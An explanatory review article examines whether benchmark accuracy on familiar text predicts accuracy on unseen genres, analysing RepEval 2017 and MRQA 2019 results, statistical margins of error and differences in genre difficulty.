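# Does in-domain accuracy on language understanding benchmarks predict accuracy on new text genres?

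## The question and the terms it needs

A language understanding benchmark is a standard test for computer models that process text. Researchers collect questions about sentences or passages, ask people for the right answers, and score each model by how often its answers match. In most benchmarks, the test questions come from the same sources as the training examples, such as the same set of film reviews or the same news sites. People who later use a model rarely apply it only to text from those sources. A company that trained a model on written complaints may want to use it on transcripts of phone calls, and may have only the benchmark score to judge how well it will work.

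A 2017 competition, RepEval 2017, seemed to show that in-domain accuracy predicts accuracy on new genres. It was a shared task, in which teams submitted systems and the organisers scored them all on the same hidden test data. In *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, the organisers, Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017), found that the systems scored almost equally well on familiar and unfamiliar sources, and inferred that they had learned "reasonably domain-independent representations" of sentence meaning. How much this inference is worth depends on what "predicts" and "domain-independent" mean. Each term has two meanings, and a claim that uses it can be true in one sense but false in the other.

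### Benchmarks and their test data

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem that defines what the model must predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known example with nine English tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Users run their model on the test items and upload its answers to a website that computes the scores. The test answers for four of the datasets are private.

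In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) distinguish a task, which is the skill being tested, from a benchmark, which ties the task to one domain of text, one dataset and one metric. For example, answering multiple-choice questions about a passage is a task, and one benchmark for it could measure accuracy on a particular sample of such questions about English personal narratives. They add that nobody has a general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task.

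Why take the test items from the training sources at all? Partly because it is easy: a team gathers one pile of examples and splits it at random, which Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, describe as the usual practice for decades. But there is also a good statistical reason. A test score is an average over n items,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

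where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item xᵢ, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. What researchers want to know is R(f), the error rate the model would have on an endless supply of such items. As Freiesleben and Zezulka set out, the average is a sound estimate of R(f) if the test items played no part in building the model, if they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and if there are enough of them.

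Text from a new source breaks the second condition because it comes from a different distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat extrapolation to other data as a separate inference that needs its own evidence. Bowman and Dahl, however, defend the same-source design. They think test sets that researchers build to defeat current models obscure the abilities a benchmark should measure. Their first criterion for a good benchmark is that a high score should imply robust *in-domain* performance. A benchmark could fully meet this criterion and still give no information about accuracy on a new genre, such as phone calls.

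### The task and the scores

Much of the evidence on new genres comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a second, the hypothesis. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, the corpus used in RepEval 2017, which was built from ten genres of written and spoken American English. One of its premises is "He turned and saw Jon sleeping in his half-tent", and the hypothesis "He saw Jon was asleep" is labelled entailment. The label would be contradiction if the hypothesis were that Jon was wide awake, and neutral if it were that Jon was tired from a long walk.

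The usual metric is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. The three NLI labels are about equally common in MultiNLI, so blind guessing scores about 33 per cent.

Accuracy is a poor metric where one answer dominates. If the task is to find the names of people and places in running text, most words are not names, and a model that marks nothing at all may be right about 95 words in 100. Researchers then turn to F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's marks that are correct) with recall (the share of the true names that it marks):

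F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that marks nothing gets an F1 of zero. F1 also depends on how common names are in the text, which makes it awkward for comparing genres. Suppose a name finder marks 80 per cent of the names and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the other words. In text where 10 words in 100 are names, its F1 is about 81 per cent. Where only 2 in 100 are names, its F1 is about 58 per cent, although its error rates on names and on other words are the same.

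### What changes with the genre

A genre is a kind of text defined by its source and style, such as travel guides or telephone speech. Researchers more often use the word "domain", and use it loosely. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, calls it an overloaded term. Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, distinguish two parts of it. Genre is communicative purpose and style, and is closely tied to the source, while topic is subject matter. The two can vary independently, since a textbook and a phone call may both be about football. In practice they tend to change together, because a new source usually brings new subjects and with them new words.

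An in-domain, or matched, test uses items from the same sources as the training data, while an out-of-domain, or mismatched, test uses items from other sources. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the test data, such as a change of genre.

MultiNLI illustrates how large such differences can be. Its fiction premises average 14.4 words, while those from Verbatim, a magazine about language, average 28.3. An automatic parser labels 97 per cent of the travel-guide premises as full sentences, but only 71 per cent of those from telephone speech. Williams and colleagues suspect that speakers interrupt each other more on the telephone because they cannot see each other. The premises also cover subjects ranging from fundraising appeals to the textile industry.

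Much else in MultiNLI stays the same across genres. The three labels do not change, and one group of 387 annotators did the work, including writing all the hypotheses. A new genre therefore means a new kind of premise, paired with hypotheses from the same group of writers. The instructions did vary slightly, because Williams and colleagues adapted them into five versions. Still, individual annotators agreed with the final label between 87 and 90 per cent of the time in every genre, which suggests that they understood the task in much the same way throughout. When researchers test on a dataset that another team built, the instructions and the annotators may change along with the text.

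Hupkes and colleagues give the formal version. The probability of meeting text x with label y factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x).

If only p(x) changes, the texts are new but the same text would still get the same label; this is covariate shift. If p(y | x) changes, the same text can get a different label, which Hupkes and colleagues call label shift. Their example is "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Researchers commonly assume that a change of domain is pure covariate shift, but Hupkes and colleagues warn that label shift may also occur unnoticed. Label shift could affect NLI too. As Williams and colleagues point out, "a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat, and annotators could decide this differently for photo captions and for government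 reports. A model that kept to the old convention would then score lower even if it understood the new text just as well.

### Two meanings of "predicts"

The claim that in-domain accuracy predicts out-of-domain accuracy may mean that a model scores about the same on both. The gap, a model's in-domain score minus its out-of-domain score, measures this. The claim may also mean that models keep the same ranking, so that the best model on familiar text is also the best on new text, even if their scores change. Three invented models, tested on two new genres, show the difference between the two meanings (scores are percentages).

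| Model | In-domain | Letters | Gap | Telephone speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 68 | 14 | 80 | 2 |
| B | 81 | 67 | 14 | 81 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 66 | 14 | 82 | −2 |

The models rank the same on letters as on the benchmark, but their accuracy is much lower. A user who picked model A for its benchmark score would have picked the right model, but it would fail far more often than the user expected. On telephone speech, the scores hardly change but the order reverses, so model A is the worst choice.

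The model with higher in-domain accuracy falls behind another on a new genre exactly when its gap exceeds the other model's gap by more than its in-domain lead. Model A leads model C by 2 points in-domain, but its gap on telephone speech is 4 points larger, so it falls behind C there. When gaps are small, models with very different in-domain scores therefore keep their order, but models with similar scores at the top of a leaderboard may not.

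A measured gap can also mislead, partly because of chance. MultiNLI has 10,000 matched and 10,000 mismatched test pairs, so at an accuracy near 70 per cent the gap has a standard error of about 0.65 points. A measured gap of one point is therefore compatible with no real gap. The more serious problem is that the two tests contain different items, and one set may be easier. Suppose a model scores 75 per cent on both tests but would have scored 80 per cent on the new genre if its developers had trained it on that genre. The unfamiliar text has lowered its accuracy by 5 points, even though the measured gap is zero.

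### Two meanings of "domain-independent"

The RepEval organisers drew a conclusion about representations as well as scores. A sentence encoder is a model, or part of one, that turns any sentence into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The simplest one that Williams and colleagues tried adds up ready-made vectors for the individual words. For NLI, their encoder-based models produce one vector u for the premise and another v for the hypothesis, and a small classifier picks a label from u, v, their difference and their element-by-element product. RepEval 2017 admitted only systems that encode each sentence as a vector in this way and barred those that align the two sentences word by word. The classifier gets all its information about a sentence from that sentence's vector, so it makes sense to ask what the vector contains.

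To call these vectors domain-independent can mean that they are equally useful across genres: a classifier fitted on some genres works on the others too. It can also mean, more strictly, that they carry no trace of genre, so that nobody could tell from the vector whether the sentence came from a travel guide or a phone call. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, list several such notions and note that they often contradict one another. Write φ(X) for the vector of a text X, and e and e′ for two genres. Absence of any trace requires

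Pᵉ(φ(X)) = Pᵉ′(φ(X)),

that is, the same spread of vectors in both genres. For usefulness, the corresponding condition in their list is that one and the same classifier, working from φ(X), is the best available in every genre. Even this does not guarantee equal scores, since the best available classifier may still make more mistakes on harder text.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that an encoder that gives every sentence the same vector removes all information about genre but is useless. They also construct a less trivial example in which each input is a single number. In the old domain, inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½ and 0 otherwise. In the new domain, inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½ and 0 otherwise. The sign of the number reveals the domain,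 yet the rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 otherwise" labels every input correctly in both domains.

Adding 1 to the old inputs and subtracting 1 from the new ones removes the trace, because both sets then fill the range from 0 to 1 and look identical. But the correct label is now 1 in the upper half for old inputs and 1 in the lower half for new ones. Any rule that labels a number correctly in one domain therefore labels it wrongly in the other, so its error rates in the two domains always add up to 100 per cent.

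Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that representations that contain no domain information are neither necessary nor sufficient for success on new domains. So Nangia and colleagues do not contradict themselves when they call the RepEval representations reasonably domain-independent and, a few pages later, "not genre-agnostic".

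### What each kind of evidence can show

Shared tasks with an out-of-domain test directly measure the gap for many systems built by different teams, but that gap also reflects differences in difficulty between the test sets. Experiments that change only the source of the text, and keep the task and labelling fixed, can attribute a loss in accuracy to the source. To study how models rank, researchers need scores from many models, preferably ones that differ widely in strength. They can then check whether out-of-domain accuracy rises with in-domain accuracy.

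All of these can miss a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being part of the task, such as heavy word overlap between premise and hypothesis. If the same annotators write the hypotheses for every genre, the same shortcut may work in every genre, and a model that relies on it will show no gap. To catch the shortcut, researchers have to build test items on which it fails. Analyses of sentence vectors can detect a trace of genre, but as the example from Zhao and colleagues shows, finding one, or finding none, doesn't settle whether the vectors are useful on new text.

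The scores of later models show whether a pattern found in the small systems of 2017 lasted. The meaning of "in-domain" is uncertain for these models, because developers train them on huge crawls of the web. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that evaluators neither know nor control what such a model was trained on. A genre missing from a benchmark's training set may be common in the crawl.

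## The RepEval 2017 shared task and its matched and mismatched scores

The RepEval 2017 shared task scored each system on five genres from the training data and five that were not in it. What these two scores can show depends on how different the two groups of genres are and how much the teams could learn about the second group while building their systems.

### Building MultiNLI

Nine of the ten genres in MultiNLI come from the Open American National Corpus, a free collection of American speech and writing. Four of these nine have training data: government documents, articles from the magazine Slate, telephone conversations from 1990 or 1991, and Berlitz travel guides. Williams and colleagues compiled the fifth training genre, fiction, from freely available works written between 1912 and 2010, including some by Agatha Christie and Isaac Asimov. The five genres without training data are face-to-face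 conversations, fundraising letters, the 9/11 Commission's report, five non-fiction books from Oxford University Press (OUP), and posts about linguistics from Verbatim. Williams and colleagues avoided genres that would be too difficult for untrained annotators.

For each premise, one of the 387 crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. As a result, the three labels were equally common and the items came in threes that shared a premise. Each of the five seen genres has between 77,000 and 84,000 training pairs, for a total of 392,702. Every genre, seen or unseen, has 2,000 test pairs and 2,000 development pairs, which developers use to compare versions of a model. No premise occurs in more than one of the training, development and test sets.

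Four more workers labelled each development and test pair, and the majority of the five labels became the official answer. In 1.8 per cent of pairs no label got three votes, and standard evaluations leave those pairs out.

Some of the five versions of the instructions served both seen and unseen genres.

| Version of the instructions | Seen genres | Unseen genres |
|---|---|---|
| Written non-fiction | Government, Slate, travel guides | OUP books, Verbatim |
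| Speech | Telephone | Face-to-face |
| Fiction | Fiction | – |
| Letters | – | Letters |
| 9/11 report | – | 9/11 report |

Three of the five unseen genres (OUP books, Verbatim and face-to-face conversation) therefore used the same instructions as a genre in the training data, although the worked examples differed from genre to genre. Only the letters and the 9/11 report had their own instructions, the report because its content could upset people.

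### The rules and the systems

The competition was about how models represent a single sentence, so Nangia and colleagues barred systems that align the two sentences, since those systems differ mainly in their alignment method. The ban covered attention between the sentences, a mechanism that lets a model use individual words of the premise while it processes the hypothesis. Systems also had to label each pair separately. Three pairs with the same premise usually have three different labels, so a system that processed them together could have inferred some labels by elimination.

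Teams had about ten weeks to develop their systems and then two weeks to label the test set, submitting at most twice a day. During those two weeks a public leaderboard showed scores on a random 25 per cent of the test items. The final scores come from the other 75 per cent, which stayed hidden, so no team could tune its system to them.

Other rules let the teams learn something about the unseen genres. The teams could not train on the development sets, which included 10,000 labelled pairs from those genres, but they could use them to choose between versions of a system. They could also use any publicly available text, including unlabelled text from the same sources as MultiNLI.

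All five teams started from a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM). An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called a vector, after each word. A BiLSTM does this in both directions, so each word's vector reflects the words before and after it. The system must then pool these word vectors into a single sentence vector, which the organisers' baseline does by averaging them.

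Vu, Pham and colleagues (2017), in *LCT-MALTA's Submission to RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, took the largest value in each position instead of the average and gave the network extra information about grammar and spelling. Nie and Bansal (2017), in *Shortcut-Stacked Sentence Encoders for Multi-Domain Inference*, used three layers of BiLSTM, each of which receives the original word vectors and the output of all earlier layers. They chose the network's size and settings using both development sets.

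Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference*, also stacked three layers, and gave some words more weight than others when pooling. They chose between versions using only the matched development set. Their team, alpha, entered a single network and an ensemble, which averages the predictions of five networks trained from different random starting values. Balazs, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Refining Raw Sentence Representations for Textual Entailment Recognition via Attention*, used a single layer with attention inside each sentence, which the rules allowed, and added an ensemble of four networks. The system in *Character-level Intra Attention Network for Natural Language Inference* (Yang, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa, 2017) builds its word vectors from letters, while the other teams started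 from existing vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of text.

### The scores

The table shows percentage accuracy on the hidden part of the test sets. UNC is the team of Nie and Bansal, Rivercorners of Balazs and colleagues, and TALP-UPC of Yang and colleagues.

| System | Matched | Mismatched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha, ensemble | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| UNC | 74.5 | 73.5 | 1.0 |
| alpha, single network | 73.5 | 73.6 | −0.1 |
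| Rivercorners, ensemble | 72.2 | 72.8 | −0.6 |
| Rivercorners, single network | 72.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| LCT-MALTA | 70.7 | 70.8 | −0.1 |
| TALP-UPC | 67.9 | 68.2 | −0.3 |
| Organisers' BiLSTM baseline | 67.0 | 67.6 | −0.6 |

The mean gap between matched and mismatched scores across the seven submissions is −0.01 points, which is effectively zero. Only one system did worse on the unseen genres.

The ranking was also nearly the same on both tests. Matched and mismatched scores correlate at 0.98 across the seven submissions, and at 0.99 if the baseline is included. The only change in order is that UNC, second on the matched test, swaps places with alpha's single network to finish third on the mismatched test.

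The weakest systems raise these correlations considerably because they score several points below the rest on both tests. Among the top five entries the correlation is 0.90, and four of those five come from two teams with two entries each. So the table is good evidence that a system 5 points better on the seen genres is also better on the unseen ones, but it provides little evidence about systems half a point apart.

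### The organisers' inference

The result surprised Nangia and colleagues. They concluded that the systems had probably learned fairly general ways of extracting meaning from text, and that the top systems were among the best general-purpose sentence encoders available. They also pointed to steady accuracy on pairs they had tagged for features such as negation. Their term "domain-independent" can only have meant useful across genres, since their own test of neighbouring vectors found clear traces of genre.

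The systems lost no accuracy on letters and the 9/11 report. The argument is that they therefore had not fitted their representations closely to fiction, travel guides and the other training genres, since a close fit would have lowered their accuracy on the new genres.

Comparing matched and mismatched scores works only if a loss of accuracy on unseen genres shows up as a gap between them. It might not if the test sets were too small, or if the unseen genres happened to be easier than the seen ones. If the unseen genres were very similar to the training data, even a system that had fitted that data closely would lose little accuracy.

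### How large a gap chance could hide

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent items as √(p(1 − p)/n). The matched and mismatched tests contain different items, so their errors add up:

SE(gap) = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

The hidden 75 per cent is about 7,500 items in each test. With UNC's accuracies of 74.5 and 73.5 per cent, the standard error of the gap is 0.72 points, which gives a 95 per cent margin of 1.4 points. UNC's gap of 1.0 point is within this margin. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in six, and UNC's gap is the largest of seven.

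The true margin is probably a little wider, because the items are not independent. If a system misreads a premise, it may get all three of its hypotheses wrong. Miller gives a formula for the standard error of such clustered items. When every cluster has m items and the scores within a cluster correlate at ρ, it amounts to multiplying the usual standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For clusters of three, the factor is 1 if the scores are unrelated and 1.73 if a system always gets all three right or all three wrong. A factor of 1.73 would give a margin of 2.4 points, but the real factor is probably much closer to 1. Miller computed a factor of 1.10 for RACE-H, a reading test with about 3.3 questions per passage. The same factor here would give a margin of about 1.5 points.

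A real loss would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 2 points, for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting a loss of 1 point equally reliably would take about 30,000 items in each test set. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, includes a calculation of this kind because ordinary test sets in the field are often too small to reliably detect the differences that researchers report.

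Averaging over the seven systems reduces sampling error less than averaging seven independent results would, because all the systems answered the same items and an easy mismatched sample would raise all their scores. If item scores correlate at 0.5 between systems, which is a guess, the mean gap still has a margin of error of about 1 point. The scores in the table therefore rule out an average loss of several points on these genres, but not a loss of about half a point.

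Other results suggest that UNC's gap is mostly noise. On the development sets, Nie and Bansal's final system scored 74.2 per cent matched and 74.7 per cent mismatched, so the gap had the opposite sign. They tried nine combinations of layers and sizes, and none scored higher on the matched development set than on the mismatched one. Using the mismatched set to choose the settings could have favoured it slightly, but they used the matched set as well.

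The baseline's gap also changes sign between the hidden portion, where it scored 67.0 matched and 67.6 mismatched, and the full test sets, where Williams and colleagues report 67.5 and 67.1. If both pairs of scores came from one trained network, it must have scored about 69.0 and 65.6 on the public quarter. That gap of more than 3 points is large even for 2,500 items per test, so the figures may come from two different training runs. Training the same network again can change its score noticeably. Balazs and colleagues trained each version of their system ten times, and their best version averaged 71.3 per cent on the matched development set, with 72.3 per cent in its best run.

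However, Chen and colleagues also tested a stronger model, which was ineligible for the competition because it uses attention between the sentences. It scored 76.8 per cent matched and 75.8 mismatched, again a gap of 1.0 point. That gap is still within the margin of error on the full test sets, but it fits the organisers' expectation that a gap might appear once systems fit the training data more closely.

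### Differences in difficulty between genres

Some genres are harder than others whether or not a model has trained on them, and a larger test would not solve this problem. The table below gives the accuracy of three models by genre. ESIM is an attention model from before the competition that Williams and colleagues reimplemented and trained on MultiNLI. The word-sum model is their simplest baseline. The Rivercorners figures are for the development sets.

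| Genre | ESIM | Word-sum model | Rivercorners |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seen* | | | |
| Fiction | 73.0 | 67.5 | 73.2 |
| Government | 74.8 | 67.5 | 75.2 |
| Slate | 67.9 | 60.6 | 67.2 |
| Telephone | 72.2 | 63.7 | 73.0 |
| Travel guides | 73.7 | 64.6 | 72.8 |
| *Unseen* | | | |
| 9/11 report | 71.9 | 63.2 | 70.5 |
| Face-to-face | 71.2 | 66.3 | 74.5 |
| Letters | 74.7 | 68.3 | 75.4 |
| OUP books | 71.7 | 62.8 | 71.5 |
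| Verbatim | 71.9 | 62.7 | 69.5 |

All three models do worst on Slate, although they trained on more than 77,000 pairs from it. ESIM gets 67.9 per cent there, more than 3 points below its score on any other genre. Letters, which none of the models trained on, is the easiest genre for two of them and almost the easiest for ESIM.

Williams and colleagues attribute Slate's difficulty to its wide range of topics. Unclear labels are a less likely explanation, because individual annotators agreed with the official label about as often on Slate (87.1 per cent) as on government documents (87.4 per cent), the genre where ESIM does best.

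ESIM averages 72.3 per cent on both the five seen genres and the five unseen ones. Without Slate, its average on the seen genres rises to 73.4, which is 1.1 points above its unseen average. The other two models show gaps of 1.2 and 1.3 points when Slate is left out. The scores in the competition may therefore be equal because models lose a little accuracy on unfamiliar text, while Slate, an unusually hard genre, lowers the matched average by about the same amount.

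But 1.1 points can't be taken as the true gap, because leaving out Slate for being hard biases the comparison. Leaving out government documents instead, the easiest seen genre for ESIM, gives a gap of −0.6 points. A gap of this size depends on which genres the designers happened to put in the matched and mismatched sets.

An estimate for new genres in general, beyond these five, should treat the genre as the unit of sampling, which leaves only five units on each side. The spread of ESIM's scores gives a standard error of 1.3 points for the gap. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small for so few units; *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such normal approximations in small samples. With the multiplier from Student's t distribution, the margin is about 3.3 points. ESIM's data are therefore compatible with a typical loss of 3 points on a new genre or a gain of 3.

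The BiLSTM baseline's accuracy by genre, published in Nangia and colleagues' report on the competition, doesn't fit this pattern. Slate, at 68.4 per cent, is the easiest seen genre, and letters, at 66.4, are the hardest of all ten. The report does not comment on the reversal. The ten figures are within 2.1 points of each other, about as much as chance would produce with 2,000 items per genre, whereas Slate's difficulty in the other three models is far too large to be chance. When Williams and colleagues trained the word-sum model on one genre at a time, Slate was again hard, with an average accuracy of 57.5 per cent. The evidence that Slate is hard is therefore stronger than the evidence against, but the baseline figures remain unexplained.

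### The missing comparison

To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, researchers would have to train the same system on the unseen genres and test it there. No team in the competition could do this, because MultiNLI has no training pairs for those genres.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, made it for the five seen genres. They trained models on one genre at a time, with 50,000 pairs each, and tested them on all five. Write SS for the score when a model trains and tests on the source genre, TT for the score when it trains and tests on the target genre, and ST for the score when it trains on the source and tests on the target. They define two losses:

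source drop = SS − ST, target drop = TT − ST.

The source drop is the gap as RepEval measured it. The target drop is the cost of unfamiliarity. The two are related by

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT),

where the last term is the difference in difficulty between the genres. When a system moves from an easy genre to a hard one, this term makes the source drop look bad even if the system generalises perfectly. When it moves to an easier genre, the same term can hide a real loss.

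Their models were pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text before being trained on NLI, and were much stronger than the systems of 2017. The large version of DeBERTa had an average F1 of 90.4 per cent on the genre it was trained on and 88.9 on the others, an average loss of 1.5 points. Its worst source drop was 5.5 points and its worst target drop 3.1. Across their NLI models, the difference in difficulty between genres accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the source drop, but only 6 per cent of the variation in the target drop. A simple gap between two MultiNLI genres therefore mostly reflects how hard the genres are.

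In the same experiment, within a given model, the score on a new genre correlated at 0.82 with the score of a model trained on that genre, and at −0.28 with the score on the genre it was trained on. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since a model trained on the easiest genre can only be tested on harder ones. Still, knowing how hard the new genre was helped predict the score much more than knowing that a model did well on its training genre, such as travel guides.

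RepEval could reliably detect only losses of at least 2 points, so it could have missed an average loss of 1.5 points on unfamiliar genres. The systems of 2017 may not have lost that much, because they trained on five genres at once, which gave them more variety, and they were weaker and fitted their training data less closely.

### How new the unseen genres were

Some of the unseen genres closely resembled genres in the training data. When Williams and colleagues trained the word-sum model on telephone conversations alone, it scored 63 per cent on face-to-face conversations, nearly a point higher than on telephone conversations. The version trained only on Slate scored highest of the single-genre models on the 9/11 report and on Verbatim. A system trained on telephone speech, Slate and three other genres is therefore quite well prepared for several of the unseen ones.

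The ready-made word vectors could also have helped. They came from a huge body of text, so they covered words that are common in letters but rare in the training genres. But they can't be the main reason for the equal scores, because the gap stayed near zero without them. TALP-UPC used no such vectors, and its gap was −0.3 points. When Chen and colleagues removed the vectors from their single network, its accuracy fell by almost 8 points on both tests, to 65.6 per cent matched and 66.0 per cent mismatched.

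Another possible explanation is that three of the unseen genres shared instructions with a training genre. If this made them easier for the systems, scores on them should have been higher than on letters and the 9/11 report. ESIM instead averaged 71.6 per cent on those three and 73.3 per cent on the other two. This is weak evidence, because there are so few genres and letters were so easy, but it does not support the idea that the wording of the instructions produced the result.

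The same group of crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres. Workers from a different platform wrote those in SNLI, an older NLI corpus, so testing models on it can help show how much this matters. SNLI takes its premises from photograph captions, and its instructions to workers relied on each caption describing a concrete scene. Williams and colleagues tested their MultiNLI models on SNLI (accuracy in per cent).

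| Model | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched | SNLI | SNLI, if trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-sum | 64.8 | 64.5 | 51.5 | 80.6 |
| BiLSTM | 66.9 | 66.9 | 50.8 | 81.5 |
| ESIM | 72.3 | 72.1 | 60.7 | 86.7 |

The two MultiNLI columns are nearly identical, as in the competition, but all three models score 11 to 17 points lower on SNLI. The last column shows how models trained on SNLI score on it, a comparison that is missing for the unseen genres. The loss measured this way is much larger. ESIM trained on MultiNLI scores 26 points lower on SNLI's captions than ESIM trained on them, and the difference for the BiLSTM is 31 points. SNLI has more training pairs, about 550,000 against 393,000, but that probably explains at most a small part of the difference.

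Some of the loss may be due to genre, because captions are an unusual kind of text. Some may come from the labels, because the two groups of workers could have followed different conventions about, for instance, whether two sentences refer to the same boat. The models may also have learned patterns in the MultiNLI workers' writing that the SNLI workers did not share. Mixing a sample of SNLI pairs into the training data raised ESIM's SNLI score to 79.7 per cent and barely changed its MultiNLI scores, so the model could learn both corpora at once. When trained on MultiNLI alone, it generalized to premises from new sources as long as the same workers wrote the hypotheses, but generalized much less well to SNLI, where the premises, writers and instructions were all different.

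## Other shared tasks that scored unseen text

Like RepEval, five other competitions scored the same systems on familiar and unfamiliar text. Some changed little except the text, while others also changed the questions and the labelling. Average scores were usually 8 to 14 points lower on the unfamiliar text, but the systems' ranking stayed mostly the same.

### Reading comprehension in MRQA 2019

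In reading comprehension, a system has to find the words in a passage that answer a question. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) converted 18 existing datasets to this format for a competition on generalisation.

The teams trained their systems on six of the datasets. SQuAD, HotpotQA and Natural Questions take their passages from Wikipedia, NewsQA from CNN articles, and TriviaQA and SearchQA from web search results. The final ranking depended only on the other twelve. For six of these, the teams could use some labelled examples to compare versions of a system but not to train it. The organisers kept the last six secret, including their names.

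The score is a form of F1 that compares the words in a system's answer with those in the reference answer. If the reference is "Pacific Ocean" and the system answers "Pacific", precision is 100 per cent, recall is 50 per cent and F1 is 67 per cent.

Ten teams took part. Most systems started from BERT or XLNet, two large pretrained networks. The winner, Baidu's D-Net, combined models built on XLNet and a similar network, ERNIE 2.0. The published scores cover nine of the teams and two baselines.

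| System | In-domain (6 datasets) | Out-of-domain (12 datasets) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net | 84.1 | 72.5 | 11.6 |
| Delphi | 82.3 | 70.8 | 11.5 |
| FT_XLNet | 82.9 | 70.5 | 12.4 |
| HLTC | 81.0 | 69.0 | 12.0 |
| BERT-cased-whole-word | 79.4 | 66.3 | 13.1 |
| CLER | 80.2 | 66.1 | 14.1 |
| Adv. Train | 76.8 | 62.2 | 14.6 |
| BERT-Large baseline | 76.3 | 61.8 | 14.5 |
| BERT-Multi-Finetune | 74.2 | 60.3 | 13.9 |
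| BERT-Base baseline | 74.7 | 58.5 | 16.2 |
| HierAtt | 71.1 | 56.1 | 15.0 |

In-domain and out-of-domain scores correlate at 0.99, about as strongly as in RepEval. Only three pairs of systems swap places, and the systems in each pair are less than 1 point apart in-domain. D-Net also has the highest F1 on 10 of the 12 individual datasets. Choosing a system by its in-domain score would therefore have worked well.

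Every system scored 11 to 16 points lower out of domain than in-domain, whereas the RepEval systems lost nothing on average. Stronger systems lost less, and a system 1 point better in-domain was on average about 1.3 points better out of domain.

The in-domain scores come from development data that the teams had while building their systems, which could have inflated the scores. The effect is probably small, because on the six held-out datasets with both a development and a test portion, the average scores on the two portions differ by only 0.1 points.

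### What else changed in MRQA

The drop of 11 to 16 points does not measure the effect of a new genre. The table below divides the twelve held-out datasets by whether their passages come from a source that also appears in the training data.

| Dataset | Passages | BERT-Large baseline | D-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Familiar source* | | | |
| RelationExtraction | Wikipedia | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| QAMR | Wikipedia | 67.4 | 76.1 |
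| ComplexWebQuestions | Web search results | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| TREC | Wikipedia | 53.6 | 66.8 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| **Average** | | 61.7 | 72.3 |
| *New source* | | | |
| QAST | Lecture transcripts | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| MCTest | Children's stories | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| BioProcess | Biology textbook | 63.6 | 75.6 |
| BioASQ | Scientific abstracts | 66.6 | 75.3 |
| TextbookQA | School science textbooks | 53.2 | 67.6 |
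| DuoRC | Film plots | 55.1 | 66.6 |
| RACE | English exams | 41.4 | 53.5 |
| **Average** | | 61.8 | 72.6 |

The two averages are almost identical for both systems. With so few datasets and such a wide spread of scores, the difference between the averages has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the passage source could still have a sizeable effect. But something else must account for much of the loss, because D-Net lost about 12 points even on datasets whose passages came from familiar sources.

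The kind of question may be one reason D-Net's accuracy varied across the unseen datasets. DROP takes its passages from Wikipedia, as half of the training datasets do, but its questions focus on reasoning about quantities, and D-Net scored only 61.5. QAST's passages are transcripts of spoken lectures, which none of the training datasets resemble, but its questions ask for names and similar items, and D-Net scored 88.8, above its in-domain average.

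The labelling also changed for RACE, TextbookQA, BioProcess and MCTest, which began as multiple-choice tests. Fisch and colleagues removed the options and kept the right answer, and they acknowledge that the passage could then contain other correct answers. A system that gave one of those would lose points despite having understood the text.

The two halves of the held-out data also differed in difficulty. All eleven systems scored 7 to 11 points higher on the six secret datasets than on the six for which the teams had examples. If familiarity had been the main influence, scores would have been higher on the datasets with examples.

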